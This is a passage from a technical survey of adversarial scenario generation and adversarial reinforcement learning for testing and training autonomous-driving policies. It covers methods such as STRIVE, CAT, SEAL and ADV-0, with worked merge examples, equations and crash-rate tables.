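plus penalties for departing from the recording, leaving the road or hitting a vehicle other than the ego vehicle. The first term is the squared distance between vehicle $i$, at position $y_t^i$, and the ego vehicle, at $\hat y_t$. The weights $\delta_{it}$ add up to one and are largest for the vehicle and moment closest to a collision, so the developer doesn't have to choose an adversary in advance. The second term penalises unlikely behaviour. Its weight, $\gamma_i = 1-\sum_t\delta_{it}$, is near zero for the vehicle about to collide and near one for the rest.

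Rempe and colleagues found that a strong traffic prior made it difficult for any vehicle to cause a collision, because the nuScenes dataset contains none. As a compromise, they relaxed the prior for the adversary, the vehicle that hits the ego vehicle. The prior keeps the surrounding traffic normal but barely constrains the adversary, which is fully constrained only by the limits of physics.

Adjusting $z$ efficiently requires information about how each small change affects the ego vehicle, which most planning software cannot provide. STRIVE therefore gives the ego vehicle a $z$ too and keeps fitting it to the real planner's behavior, so that the network can be used in place of the planner. A scene with ten vehicles takes six to seven minutes. Estimating each effect by rerunning the planner instead was about 40 times slower.

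In *SAGA*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate the effects through the driving policy itself instead of a stand-in, which works only if the policy allows such calculations. They report a success rate 25 per cent higher than that of black-box search, but only 2 per cent higher than that of KING, an earlier method. A success is a collision under the current policy, so the rate does not measure how many of the crashes a better policy could have avoided.

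STRIVE checks whether each collision it creates could have been avoided. It keeps the other vehicles on their new paths and searches for a path that would have let the ego vehicle avoid the collision. If it finds none, it discards the scene. Rempe and colleagues tried this on a simple rule-based planner, which collided in 1.2 per cent of the original scenes and 27.4 per cent of the altered ones. The search found that 86.8 per cent of the new collisions were avoidable. About 24 of every 100 scenes that went through the process were therefore usable, and each usable scene took roughly 27 minutes of computing.

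The check can pass a scene too easily, because the search for an escape uses every other vehicle's future movements. The ego vehicle did not have this information, and a human driver might not have seen the danger in time either. A scene can also fail the check because the search missed an escape that exists.

Rempe and colleagues then used the scenes to improve the planner. Tuning its settings on a mixture of ordinary and altered scenes lowered its collision rate from 68.6 to 51.4 per cent in hard scenes not used for tuning, but raised it from 4.6 to 6 per cent in ordinary ones. A version that switched to separate settings when traffic looked dangerous lowered the rate in hard scenes to 54.3 per cent without raising it in ordinary ones. Many of the remaining collisions happened because the planner could not change lanes at all, which changing its settings would not fix.

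### One merge, two methods

In the earlier example, a car leaves the bend of a ramp at 15 metres per second and takes seven seconds to reach the freeway speed of 29. Suppose this ego vehicle then moves into the next lane, 12 metres in front of a van that has kept a steady speed. The gap is tight, but nobody has to brake.

Adaptive stress testing would vary the van's acceleration and the errors in the ego vehicle's measurements of it. If the van gains only half a metre per second every second, it closes the 12-metre gap in the seven seconds and hits the ego vehicle as it moves over. A careful policy would detect the approaching van and wait, so the search would also add errors that make the van appear slower than it is. The search would probably find a scene in which the van speeds up undetected, and training on that scene teaches the policy to leave more room when its speed estimates are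 uncertain.

The exact form of the reward affects which crash the search finds. Suppose the van's acceleration normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second squared, independently each second. The steady gain is then one standard deviation from normal for seven seconds, and its penalty is $7\log 2\approx 4.9$. The van could also make up the distance by gaining 1.9 metres per second in the first second and then holding its speed. That is 3.8 standard deviations from normal for only one second, and its penalty is $\log 4.8\approx 1.6$, so the search would choose the sudden burst.

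But under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume, the steady gain is about 37 times as likely, because the logarithm of the probability falls with the square of $M$. Their reward only approximates probability, so a search for the most likely failure can return one much less likely than another.

STRIVE would change the traffic rather than the sensors, using a traffic model trained on freeways. If its changes begin three seconds after the bend, the van has four seconds to make up the 12 metres, so it has to gain 1.5 metres per second every second. Once the van is the closest vehicle to a collision, the traffic prior hardly restrains it, while the vehicles around it continue to drive normally. STRIVE might instead brake the vehicle in front of the gap.

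STRIVE then searches for a way to avoid the collision. Five seconds after the bend, the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second with half of its 200-metre lane left. If it brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, the van passes and is 10 metres clear of it about three seconds later, when the ego vehicle still has about 25 metres of lane left. STRIVE keeps the scene because the collision is avoidable.

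If another car is following the van closely, the ego vehicle can still avoid a collision by stopping on the ramp. The check could accept even stopping there as an escape, because the scene ends before another vehicle comes down the ramp behind it.

### Letting a language model choose the hazard

Both methods would change the van but not the road. To create a different kind of danger, a developer has to specify it first. Researchers have begun to do this with language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about traffic and accidents.

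*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes ScenGE, a system that starts from a short description of a harmless scene. It looks up relevant entries in a collection of 27 driving regulations, 100 driving-test questions and 14 typical pre-crash situations from an NHTSA catalogue. A language model then invents a road user that endangers the self-driving car, and specifies its type, position and behaviour, the kind of road and the state of the traffic lights. These details go into a program that runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They do not include cones or signs, so ScenGE would need an extension to create scenes with closed lanes.

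In a separate stage, ScenGE changes the surrounding traffic to make the encounter more dangerous. It picks the four of ten background vehicles that matter most to the encounter and changes 60 per cent of each one's path. The changes move these vehicles closer to the ego vehicle and into positions that hide the adversary, while a penalty discourages jerky movement. In one example, a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction while one vehicle blocks the view and another occupies the lane the ego vehicle could have swerved into. Changing six vehicles caused fewer collisions than changing four, perhaps because the ego vehicle drove more cautiously when the traffic was obviously chaotic.

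Liu and colleagues report that ScenGE takes 0.024 hours of graphics-processor time per scene, or about a minute and a half, against 0.06 to 0.17 hours for three older methods. Three driving policies collided in 82 per cent of ScenGE's scenes on average. The paper's reported improvement of 31.96 per cent is the difference in percentage points from the average of five other methods. The best of these, ChatScene, reached 75.1 per cent, 6.9 points below ScenGE. Leaving out the 14 pre-crash situations lowered the collision rate by only 1.5 points, which suggests that the language model relied little on that record of real accidents.

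A high collision rate means little if the crashes were unavoidable, and ScenGE, unlike STRIVE, does not search for a way the car could have escaped. But in a training experiment, one policy that had practised on ScenGE's scenes collided in 3.1 per cent of scenes on routes it had not seen, compared with 4.3 per cent after practising on ChatScene's. If the test scenes were as hard as the training scenes, most of the crashes in ScenGE's scenes must have been avoidable.

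Chen and colleagues give a model more direct control in VILTA, a system developed partly by Xiaomi's car division. During training, VILTA picks the vehicle nearest to the self-driving car and selects a dangerous manoeuvre for it from a fixed table. For example, a vehicle ahead in the same lane brakes suddenly, and one in the lane to the left cuts in. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, then receives a map of the scene and edits that vehicle's expected path to carry out the manoeuvre. The model therefore controls how the danger unfolds, but only within the kinds of danger listed in the table.

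The model's raw path may be impossible to drive, so VILTA smooths it, blends its beginning with the vehicle's expected path to prevent sudden jumps, and has a simulated controller steer the vehicle along it. Asking the model to edit an existing path worked better than asking for a new one. The paths it created from scratch were varied, but they came no closer to the ego vehicle than ordinary traffic did. Chen and colleagues ran the model through a free public service and do not report how long each scene took to create.

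In three simulated towns, a policy trained with VILTA crashed in 34 per cent of hard test runs. Policies trained with two other methods, including CAT, which also generates dangerous scenes during training, crashed in 48 and 57 per cent. But VILTA's editor produced the hard tests, so its policy had practised on the same kinds of danger. In ordinary simulated traffic, where no method had this advantage, the rates were closer, at 21, 25 and 29 per cent.

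### Generating what the sensors see

All these methods produce positions and paths. That is enough for a policy that works from a map of the vehicles around it, and STRIVE assumes that its planner has accurate positions for everything. But Waymo's June recall concerned software that may have failed to recognise a construction zone. Reproducing such a mistake requires simulated camera images and, for many cars, simulated readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

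One way to get them is to reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and view it from new positions. Waymo (2026) argues that such reconstructions break down when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, because the cameras never saw what should now be in view. A world model predicts the missing parts instead. At each step it generates the next set of sensor data $x_{t+1}$ from the data so far, the ego vehicle's latest action $a_t$ and a description $c$ of the scene:

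$$x_{t+1}\sim p(x\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\;a_t,\;c)$$

The result looks complete, but any part the cameras didn't record is a guess. If a wall hides the freeway from the ramp, the model has to generate the traffic behind it without footage.

Waymo built its World Model on Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. The model was then trained further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can steer a simulation by changing the self-driving car's actions, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users, or by describing what they want in words. They can also feed in ordinary dashcam video and get back what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded, which could help reconstruct crashes. A more efficient version handles longer scenes, including one in which the car drives round a vehicle stopped in a freeway lane with fast traffic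 alongside.

These descriptions come from Waymo, which gives no figures for its claims that the World Model maintains good realism on new routes and that the efficient version needs far less computing. The Decoder noted that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The examples include a tornado, an elephant and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way, but no row of cones. Two months after the announcement, Waymo's cars began driving into closed lanes in Phoenix. Engineers must still decide which scenes the car needs, even with a tool that can generate almost any scene, so these incidents don't show that the World Model works badly.

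*Challenger*, a paper by Xu, Li and colleagues presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, provides measurements for a smaller system. The system turns a recorded nuScenes scene into a dangerous one as seen by six cameras. It picks a background vehicle at random and generates a batch of possible paths for it with a diffusion model, a network that produces realistic examples by gradually removing noise. It then simulates how the vehicle would follow each path and scores the results. A path scores well if it comes close to the ego vehicle, and badly if it leaves the road or hits anything. The system makes slightly altered copies of the best paths and repeats the process. Only the winning path goes to the image generator, because generating video for every candidate would be far too slow.

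Challenger prevents ramming more strictly than STRIVE does. It discards a scene if the adversary's path hits anything, or if the ego vehicle could no longer drive its original recorded path safely. In every remaining scene, the ego vehicle can therefore avoid a collision by doing what the human driver did in the recording. Such scenes can reveal a policy that misreads an aggressive neighbouring vehicle and steers into it, but they cannot test whether the policy would brake or swerve when it has to.

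Creating one scene takes nearly 14 minutes on a server with four graphics processors, and about half of that time goes to generating the images. Xu and colleagues tested four driving models on these scenes. To separate the effect of the artificial images from that of the dangerous driving, they also regenerated the original, uneventful scenes with the same image generator. The table gives the average share of planned paths that led to a collision within three seconds.

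| Driving model | Recorded images | Same scenes, generated images | Dangerous scenes, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

Generated images alone made each model slightly worse, so the fairer baseline is its performance on generated images without the dangerous driving. Against that baseline, the dangerous driving raised the collision rate by a factor of 7 to 19. The models also shared weaknesses. When one collided in a scene, each of the others also collided in 45 to 85 per cent of cases.

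These were open-loop tests, so the figures do not predict how often the models would crash if they were driving. Xu and colleagues say that they do not intend the videos to be used to train cars for the road. Their system does not generate lidar data.

### How realistic are the scenes?

Researchers measure realism in several ways, and each measure has limits. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a simpler method that controlled one adversary's acceleration and used no traffic model. STRIVE's adversaries accelerated about half as hard (0.98 against 2 metres per second squared), drove into areas closed to traffic less often (10.8 against 16.5 per cent) and stayed closer to paths that people had driven in the recordings. Their behaviour was also much more likely under the traffic model's prior, but STRIVE uses that prior to build its scenes, so a good score on this measure is to be expected.

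More fundamentally, all these measures give higher scores to ordinary driving. Drivers do sometimes brake at 6 metres per second squared to avoid something like a mattress, but this would score badly on acceleration and resemble few recorded paths. The recordings contain so little dangerous driving that a model trained on them cannot reliably distinguish a manoeuvre that happens once in a million merges from one that never happens.

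Researchers disagree about whether gentle or extreme motion by the adversary is better. Rempe and colleagues treat gentle acceleration as a sign of realism, while Chen and colleagues present the more extreme acceleration and steering of VILTA's adversaries as evidence that its scenes are challenging and varied. Both readings are reasonable, but a developer could not tell a realistic emergency from an absurd one by looking at either number alone.

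Asking people to judge the scenes avoids some of these difficulties. Liu and colleagues showed 40 videos of ScenGE's scenes to 30 licensed drivers, who rated them 4.77 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger. The drivers saw no real near misses for comparison, so the plausibility score is hard to interpret. People are also poor judges of how often an event happens, though they can usually tell whether it could.

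Xu and colleagues automatically scored the generated video for image quality and for whether objects keep their appearance from one frame to the next. The dangerous scenes scored 0.35 for image quality and 0.81 for consistency, slightly below the original recordings' 0.38 and 0.83. A sharp, steady video with one cone missing could still score well on both measures. The driving models behaved similarly on recorded and regenerated images, which is better evidence, but Xu and colleagues could check this only for ordinary scenes. The image generator also learned from nuScenes, so its pictures may be least reliable in the aggressive encounters that Challenger is designed to produce.

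A developer can also stage a scene with a real car. Liu and colleagues staged two scenes similar to ScenGE's on a closed road, at reduced speed, and ran each 15 times. In 11 runs of the first, the test car reacted too late to a pedestrian stepping out from a hidden position. In 9 runs of the second, it failed to avoid an accelerating scooter during a left turn. The dangers were therefore not products of the simulator. But Liu and colleagues do not identify the car or its software and report no runs in easier versions of the scenes, so the failures may be due as much to a weak test car as to the scenes.

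## How does a car train against a worst-case opponent?

A fixed set of dangerous scenes becomes less useful as the driving policy improves. Once the ego vehicle has learned to leave room for a van that speeds up beside the ramp, that scene has little more to teach, and the remaining mistakes lie in scenes that nobody has generated yet. Adversarial training therefore changes the adversary as the policy learns. The aim is still the best return against the most harmful behaviour permitted:

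$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\psi\in\Psi}\;J(\theta,\psi),\qquad J(\theta,\psi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R_t\Big]$$

As before, $\theta$ stands for the driving policy's parameters, $R_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ for the discount factor. The adversary's parameters, $\psi$, determine how another vehicle moves. $\Psi$ is the set of adversaries that the developer permits, and $T$ is the last step of the scene. $J$ is the policy's average return against that adversary, taken over starting scenes and any randomness in how the two sides behave.

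In practice, training alternates between the driving policy and the adversary, and the two can end up repeating the same strategies. Suppose the ego vehicle can merge ahead of a van or behind it, and the van can speed up or slow down. The policy learns to merge behind a van that always speeds up. The adversary then learns to slow the van down, the policy learns to merge ahead, and the adversary goes back to speeding up. A better policy would respond to what the van is doing, but the policy is unlikely to learn this unless it keeps training against both kinds of van.

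### Robots that learned while being pushed

The driving methods build on work with simulated robots. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained one network to move a robot and a second network to push it off balance. In the walking task, the adversary applied forces to both feet. At each step, the adversary received the negative of the robot's reward, which makes this a zero-sum game. They trained the robot's policy for a while with the adversary frozen, then trained the adversary with the robot's policy frozen, and repeated the cycle. They warn that a robot facing an adversary that never changes may learn to cope only with that adversary's particular pushes.

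The opponent applies forces because many errors in a simulator act like forces. If a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for instance, the extra friction pushes back against a sliding foot. A robot that copes with pushes should therefore also cope with a real floor that differs from the simulated one.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five tasks, starting from different random settings. On the four harder tasks, policies trained against an adversary earned more reward on average than policies trained without one, even in tests where the adversary didn't push them. This is encouraging for driving because training on hard cases can make a policy worse at easy ones, as happened when Rempe and colleagues tuned their planner on STRIVE's scenes.

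The limit on the adversary's force sets how bad the worst case can be. With no force, the method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. As the force grows, training concentrates on a smaller and worse fraction of outcomes, much as it does when $\alpha$ is lowered in the conditional value at risk. Too much force makes learning unstable, and the robot learns nothing from an adversary that can always knock it over, as with the truck that may ram the ego vehicle at will.

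Pinto and colleagues also point out that an adversary in a simulator can do things no real opponent can, such as suddenly change the friction of the ground. An adversary could similarly move cones or hide signs, but the driving methods described below only change how another vehicle moves.

Ideally, training would end at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains why this equilibrium is hard to find when neural networks control both sides. The return changes in complicated ways as the networks' parameters change, so an adjustment that looks best locally may lead away from the equilibrium. Researchers therefore approximate the equilibrium and test whether the resulting policy performs well.

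### Choosing a plausible collision

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, applied the idea to recorded traffic. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who replayed nuPlan traffic around a car that left its path.) CAT, short for closed-loop adversarial training, starts from a nine-second scene in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. It keeps the first second, $X$, and gives one other vehicle a new path, $Y^{\text{op}}$, for the remaining eight. It looks for a path that is likely both to occur and to cause a collision:

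$$P(Y^{\text{ego}},Y^{\text{op}}\mid \text{collision},X)\;\propto\;P(Y^{\text{op}}\mid X)\;P(Y^{\text{ego}}\mid Y^{\text{op}},X)\;P(\text{collision}\mid Y^{\text{ego}},Y^{\text{op}})$$

The first factor on the right is the traffic prior. An existing prediction network proposes 32 paths for the other vehicle and gives a probability for each. The second factor describes how the ego vehicle would respond. CAT estimates this from the ego vehicle's five most recent runs through the same scene, because a half-trained policy doesn't drive like a person and a model of human drivers would predict it badly. The third factor is the likelihood of a collision. CAT sets it to $0.99^k$ if the two paths first overlap at step $k$, and to zero if they never overlap. At ten steps a second, the value is 0.90 for a collision after one second and 0.45 for one after eight seconds, which reflects how quickly traffic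 predictions become unreliable.

Suppose that CAT is choosing between two paths for a van. On the first, which has a prior probability of 0.30, the van speeds up a little and hits the ego vehicle after three seconds in one of the five stored runs. On the second, which has a probability of 0.05, it cuts in sharply and hits the ego vehicle after two seconds in all five. If the stored runs count equally, the scores are

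$$0.30\times\tfrac{1}{5}\times 0.99^{30}\approx 0.044\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05\times 1\times 0.99^{20}\approx 0.041$$

CAT picks the milder path. The policy then drives through the altered scene, learns from it, and replaces the oldest stored run with its latest one. Once no stored run collides with the milder path, that path's score drops to zero and CAT switches to the sharper one.

In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, CAT took 3.3 seconds per scene and STRIVE took 153, while both caused a trained policy to crash in about two-thirds of scenes. At those rates, 10,000 training scenes would take CAT about nine hours and STRIVE nearly 18 days.

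CAT's speed depends on two simplifications. It fixes the adversary's path before the scene starts, so the van cannot respond if the ego vehicle does something new. It also treats causing a collision as equivalent to minimising the ego vehicle's return. Zhang and colleagues prove this equivalence only for a policy that always heads for its destination, in scenes that end at the first collision. A car that stops at the end of a ramp does not meet the first condition, and it can lose most of its return without a collision.

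To test the method, Zhang and colleagues split 500 scenes into 400 for training and 100 for testing. They trained the same kind of policy in four ways, changing only the traffic it drove in.

| Traffic during training | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes in CAT's traffic | Route completed in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
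| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| CAT, attacks updated during training | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

The results in recorded traffic are a fairer comparison than those against CAT's attacks, which the CAT-trained policy had practised against. In recorded traffic, the crash rate was 17.2 per cent when the attacks were generated once and 13.4 per cent when they were updated. Rule-based attacks also reduced crashes, but a policy trained on them completed ten percentage points less of its route, so it may have avoided some crashes just by driving less.

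### An adversary that reacts

*SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) changed how the adversary chooses its path and how it drives. CAT's adversaries often head straight for the ego vehicle without trying to avoid it. They also get no credit for forcing it to brake hard or swerve, however dangerous that might be in real traffic.

SEAL still draws 32 candidate paths from the same kind of prediction network. A second network, trained on simulated encounters, predicts two scores for each path. One is $e^{-d/8}$, where $d$ is the smallest distance between the vehicles, so a near miss at two metres scores 0.78. The other score is higher the more the ego vehicle has to depart from its earlier path. SEAL adds the two scores and picks the path with the highest total.

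The adversary follows that path until shortly before the most dangerous moment, then reacts to the ego vehicle using one-second manoeuvres that SEAL learned from simulated drives ending in collisions or near misses. It might brake in front of the ego vehicle or cut it off. These reactions make the adversary harder to beat with a single memorised response.

Stoler and colleagues also used a harder test of 100 recorded scenes, which they selected for signs of danger and left unaltered. The figures below are medians over four training runs. A scene counts as a success if the ego vehicle reaches its destination.

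| Training | Success | Crash | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 28% | 38% | 33% |
| CAT | 24% | 38% | 37% |
| SEAL | 38% | 29% | 33% |

On these scenes, training with CAT was no better than training without an adversary. In ordinary recorded scenes, CAT reduced the crash rate from 21 to 15 per cent, but the ego vehicle left the road more often, in 36 per cent of scenes rather than 28. A policy may learn to avoid collisions by swerving off the road, which would look like an improvement in a test that counts only collisions. SEAL had the same 15 per cent crash rate as CAT, and its vehicle left the road in 27 per cent of scenes.

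Across all the tests, Stoler and colleagues report that the SEAL-trained policy's success rate was 21.5 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative's. But it still failed in most of the hard scenes, while the paths that human drivers had taken succeeded in 97 per cent of those scenes when replayed in the simulator.

In one of the hard scenes, a merge, the human driver moved safely into the right-hand lane. A policy trained with GOOSE, another attack generator, moved over too early and hit a vehicle. The CAT-trained policy hesitated and slowed down, and the vehicle behind ran into it. The SEAL-trained policy found a large enough gap and allowed for the vehicle following closely. A single scene cannot establish a pattern, and the vehicle behind kept to its recorded path, so it could not brake as a real driver might have. Still, the CAT-trained car failed much as one would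 expect if its policy had learned to guard against the vehicle ahead more than the one behind.

### Attacking the whole return

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, in which an adversary tries to make the ego vehicle's score as low as possible by any means. The ego vehicle earns a point for each metre of progress, a small bonus for speed and 10 points for reaching its destination. It loses 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road, and either one ends the scene.

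On a ramp, ADV-0 picks up failures that CAT would miss. If a van stays alongside until the ego vehicle has to stop at the end of its lane, there is no collision, so CAT gives the van's path a score of zero. ADV-0 counts the lost progress, lost speed and missing bonus, so the path may score as badly for the ego vehicle as a crash.

A separate experiment measured the effect of how attacks are selected. The researchers simulated 32 possible attacks in each of 20 scenes, at four training stages and with five random seeds, for a total of 12,800 runs. When they selected attacks for collisions alone, the ego vehicle crashed in 57 per cent of scenes and failed in some other way in 8 per cent. When they selected for the lowest estimated return, crashes fell to 51 per cent and other failures rose to 21 per cent. The ego vehicle's average return was 43.2 against randomly selected paths, 34.6 against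 the collision-seeking attacks and 29.9 against ADV-0's attacks.

An adversary that simply minimised the return would soon choose absurd paths. ADV-0 therefore penalises it for departing from the traffic prior $p$. If $q$ is the adversary's own distribution over paths $Y$, the adversary maximises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}[J(Y)]\;-\;\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(Y)}{p(Y)}\right]$$

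$J(Y)$ is the ego vehicle's expected return when the other vehicle takes path $Y$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The number $\tau$, called the temperature, sets the price of moving apart. The best distribution has a simple form:

$$q^*(Y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(Y)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, put $q^*$ into the objective, which then becomes $\tau\log Z-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. Only the second term depends on $q$, and it is largest, at zero, when $q=q^*$. The adversary therefore keeps every path that the traffic prior allows, but makes each one more or less likely according to the damage it does.

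ADV-0 approximates this by drawing 32 paths from a network trained on recorded traffic and choosing among them with probability proportional to $e^{-J/\tau}$. The factor $p$ drops out because likely paths are already drawn more often. Simulating all 32 would take too long, so ADV-0 compares each path with the ego vehicle's five latest runs and works out geometrically how much progress the vehicle would have made and whether it would have crashed. In the 12,800 runs, this shortcut picked the worst path 61 per cent of the time and had it among its top four 84 per cent of the time.

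### How much worse than average?

The temperature controls how often the ego vehicle faces the worst candidate path. For example, a van might have three possible paths that would give the ego vehicle returns of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The table gives the probability that ADV-0 chooses each path.

| Temperature | Return 0.5 | Return 0.4 | Return 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 5% | 94% |
| 1 | 28% | 31% | 41% |
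| 5 | 32% | 33% | 35% |

At a temperature of 0.1, for example, the three weights are $e^{-5}\approx 0.007$, $e^{-4}\approx 0.018$ and $e^{-1}\approx 0.368$, and the last makes up 94 per cent of their sum. The worst path's share approaches 100 per cent as the temperature approaches zero, while at a temperature of 5 the choice is almost random.

Temperatures near zero are closest to the original min-max objective, but they trained worse policies than a temperature of 0.1 did. According to the paper, this is probably because such an aggressive adversary overwhelms the ego vehicle early in training. The vehicle may then crash whatever it does, and it learns nothing from crashes it can't avoid. The policy also sees less variety, so it can more easily end up chasing the adversary's latest move, as in the example of the van that speeds up and slows down. A temperature of 5 also trained worse policies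 than 0.1, because the adversary rarely exposed a weakness.

A developer cannot simply copy the temperature of 0.1, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Average returns in the ADV-0 experiments run from about 30 to 50. If these returns went into the formula without rescaling, a path that lowered the ego vehicle's return by one point more than another path would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely, and a temperature of 0.1 would have almost the same effect as a temperature of zero.

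### Keeping up with the policy

Choosing among 32 paths works only if at least one is dangerous. As the policy improves, the paths that still make it fail become rarer, and a network trained on ordinary traffic seldom generates them. ADV-0 therefore also trains the network that generates the paths.

It does this with preference learning, a technique that developers also use to train language models on people's choices between two answers. Here the comparison is automatic. ADV-0 takes two proposed paths for the same scene and prefers $Y_w$, the one that leaves the ego vehicle with the lower estimated return, to $Y_l$. It skips pairs whose returns differ by less than five points or whose paths are less than two metres apart, since the estimate could easily rank them wrongly. Training then lowers the loss

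$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{q_\psi(Y_w)}{p(Y_w)}-\log\frac{q_\psi(Y_l)}{p(Y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $q_\psi$ is the adversary's network, $p$ is a frozen copy from before adversarial training, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the difference into a probability. Lowering the loss makes the more damaging path more likely relative to the other, compared with what the frozen copy would have proposed. Only the ranking of the two paths matters, so the method can tolerate errors in the estimated returns as long as the order is right. The constant $Z$, which nobody can calculate for all possible paths, cancels out.

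ADV-0 repeats the comparisons with the ego vehicle's latest runs throughout training. In one experiment, the researchers trained the adversary on preferences only once, against the initial policy, and then left it unchanged for a million steps. The resulting policy crashed in 37.8 per cent of test scenes, compared with 34.4 per cent for a policy trained only on recorded traffic and 25.5 per cent for one trained with updated preferences. This suggests that an outdated adversary can be worse than none, though the test used one learning algorithm, TD3, and the numbers might differ for others. The updates add training time, with a million steps taking 5.9 hours on two graphics cards, against 4 hours for CAT.

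### How much safer were the policies?

The main experiment trained policies with six reinforcement-learning algorithms and five random seeds each. Like the CAT study, it used 500 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in the MetaDrive simulator. The researchers tested each policy in recorded traffic and against attacks from four sources: ADV-0, CAT, a third generator called SAGE, and hand-written rules. The table gives the average crash rate over all six algorithms.

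| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Rule-based attacks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 0.159 | 0.289 | 0.271 | 0.263 | 0.217 | 0.240 |
| ADV-0 without preference learning | 0.167 | 0.317 | 0.299 | 0.270 | 0.239 | 0.258 |
| CAT | 0.183 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.307 | 0.261 | 0.279 |
| Rule-based attacks | 0.201 | 0.331 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.279 | 0.287 |
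| Log replay | 0.209 | 0.374 | 0.368 | 0.339 | 0.310 | 0.320 |

ADV-0 had the lowest crash rate in every column, including against attacks it had not trained on. Its mean was a quarter lower than log replay's and 14 per cent lower than CAT's. For a single algorithm, crash rates typically varied by two to four percentage points between seeds, about as much as the gap between ADV-0 and CAT. But ADV-0's mean was lower than CAT's for all six algorithms, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. In recorded traffic alone, CAT did better with only one algorithm, TD3, which Zhang and colleagues had used. There the CAT policy crashed in 16 per cent of scenes and the ADV-0 policy in 18.7 per cent.

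The ADV-0 policies also completed more of their routes, an average of 71 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent for CAT and 64.4 per cent for log replay, so they did not avoid crashes by standing still.

Even the best policies crashed in about 16 per cent of the ordinary recorded scenes, each nine seconds long. The researchers had picked these scenes for their complicated interactions between vehicles, so the rate is a poor guide to everyday driving. Some crashes may also have happened because the replayed vehicles could not brake for the ego vehicle. But when Stoler and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own paths through a test set of the same kind, there were no crashes, so every scene had at least one safe path, which the policies often failed to find.

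The policies were much simpler than the software in a commercial car. They sensed their surroundings with 30 simulated laser beams that reached 50 metres, and most of the traffic was urban. In the earlier ramp example, the gap the ego vehicle needs starts about 50 metres behind it, at the limit of that range. Freeway traffic at 29 metres per second covers that distance in 1.7 seconds, so a policy with these sensors would have trouble merging however well it was trained.

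To check whether the benefit extends beyond generated attacks, the researchers searched the dataset for real events that the policies had not trained on. They looked for four kinds of scene:

- The time to collision fell below 0.4 seconds.
- One road user crossed a spot less than a second after another had left it.
- A vehicle braked or changed its acceleration sharply.
- The vehicles moved in an unusual pattern.

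In these scenes, with other vehicles programmed to react, the ADV-0 policies had a near miss 63 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for CAT and 90 per cent for log replay. Only braking harder than 6 metres per second squared could have prevented a collision 34 per cent of the time with ADV-0, 45 per cent with CAT and 70 per cent with log replay. The results for these scenes don't cover crashes, and a near miss means coming close without colliding, so a policy could in principle lower its near-miss rate by crashing instead. That explanation is unlikely because hard braking was also needed less often. The tests took place in the simulator, so they cannot show whether the benefit carries over to real roads.

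Extra training with ADV-0 also reduced the mean crash rates of two existing planners, PlanTF from 35.7 to 26.3 per cent and SMART from 39.6 to 30.5 per cent. These planners propose a path several seconds long for a separate controller to follow. Both still crashed more often than the average policy trained from scratch with ADV-0. The paper gives two possible reasons. The planners had learned by imitating people, so they had little experience of recovering from trouble. They also reacted late, because the controller keeps following the old path until the planner produces a new one.

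### Does the theorem guarantee anything?

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also proves that training converges to a unique equilibrium, but only in an idealised game where each side solves its problem exactly. The paper acknowledges that the real procedure differs from this game because it estimates returns, samples a limited number of paths and does not apply the same penalty to both sides.

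A second theorem is more ambitious. It gives a minimum for the policy's return in real traffic, based on its return against the adversary:

$$J_{\text{real}}\;\ge\;J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\psi\,\|\,p)}$$

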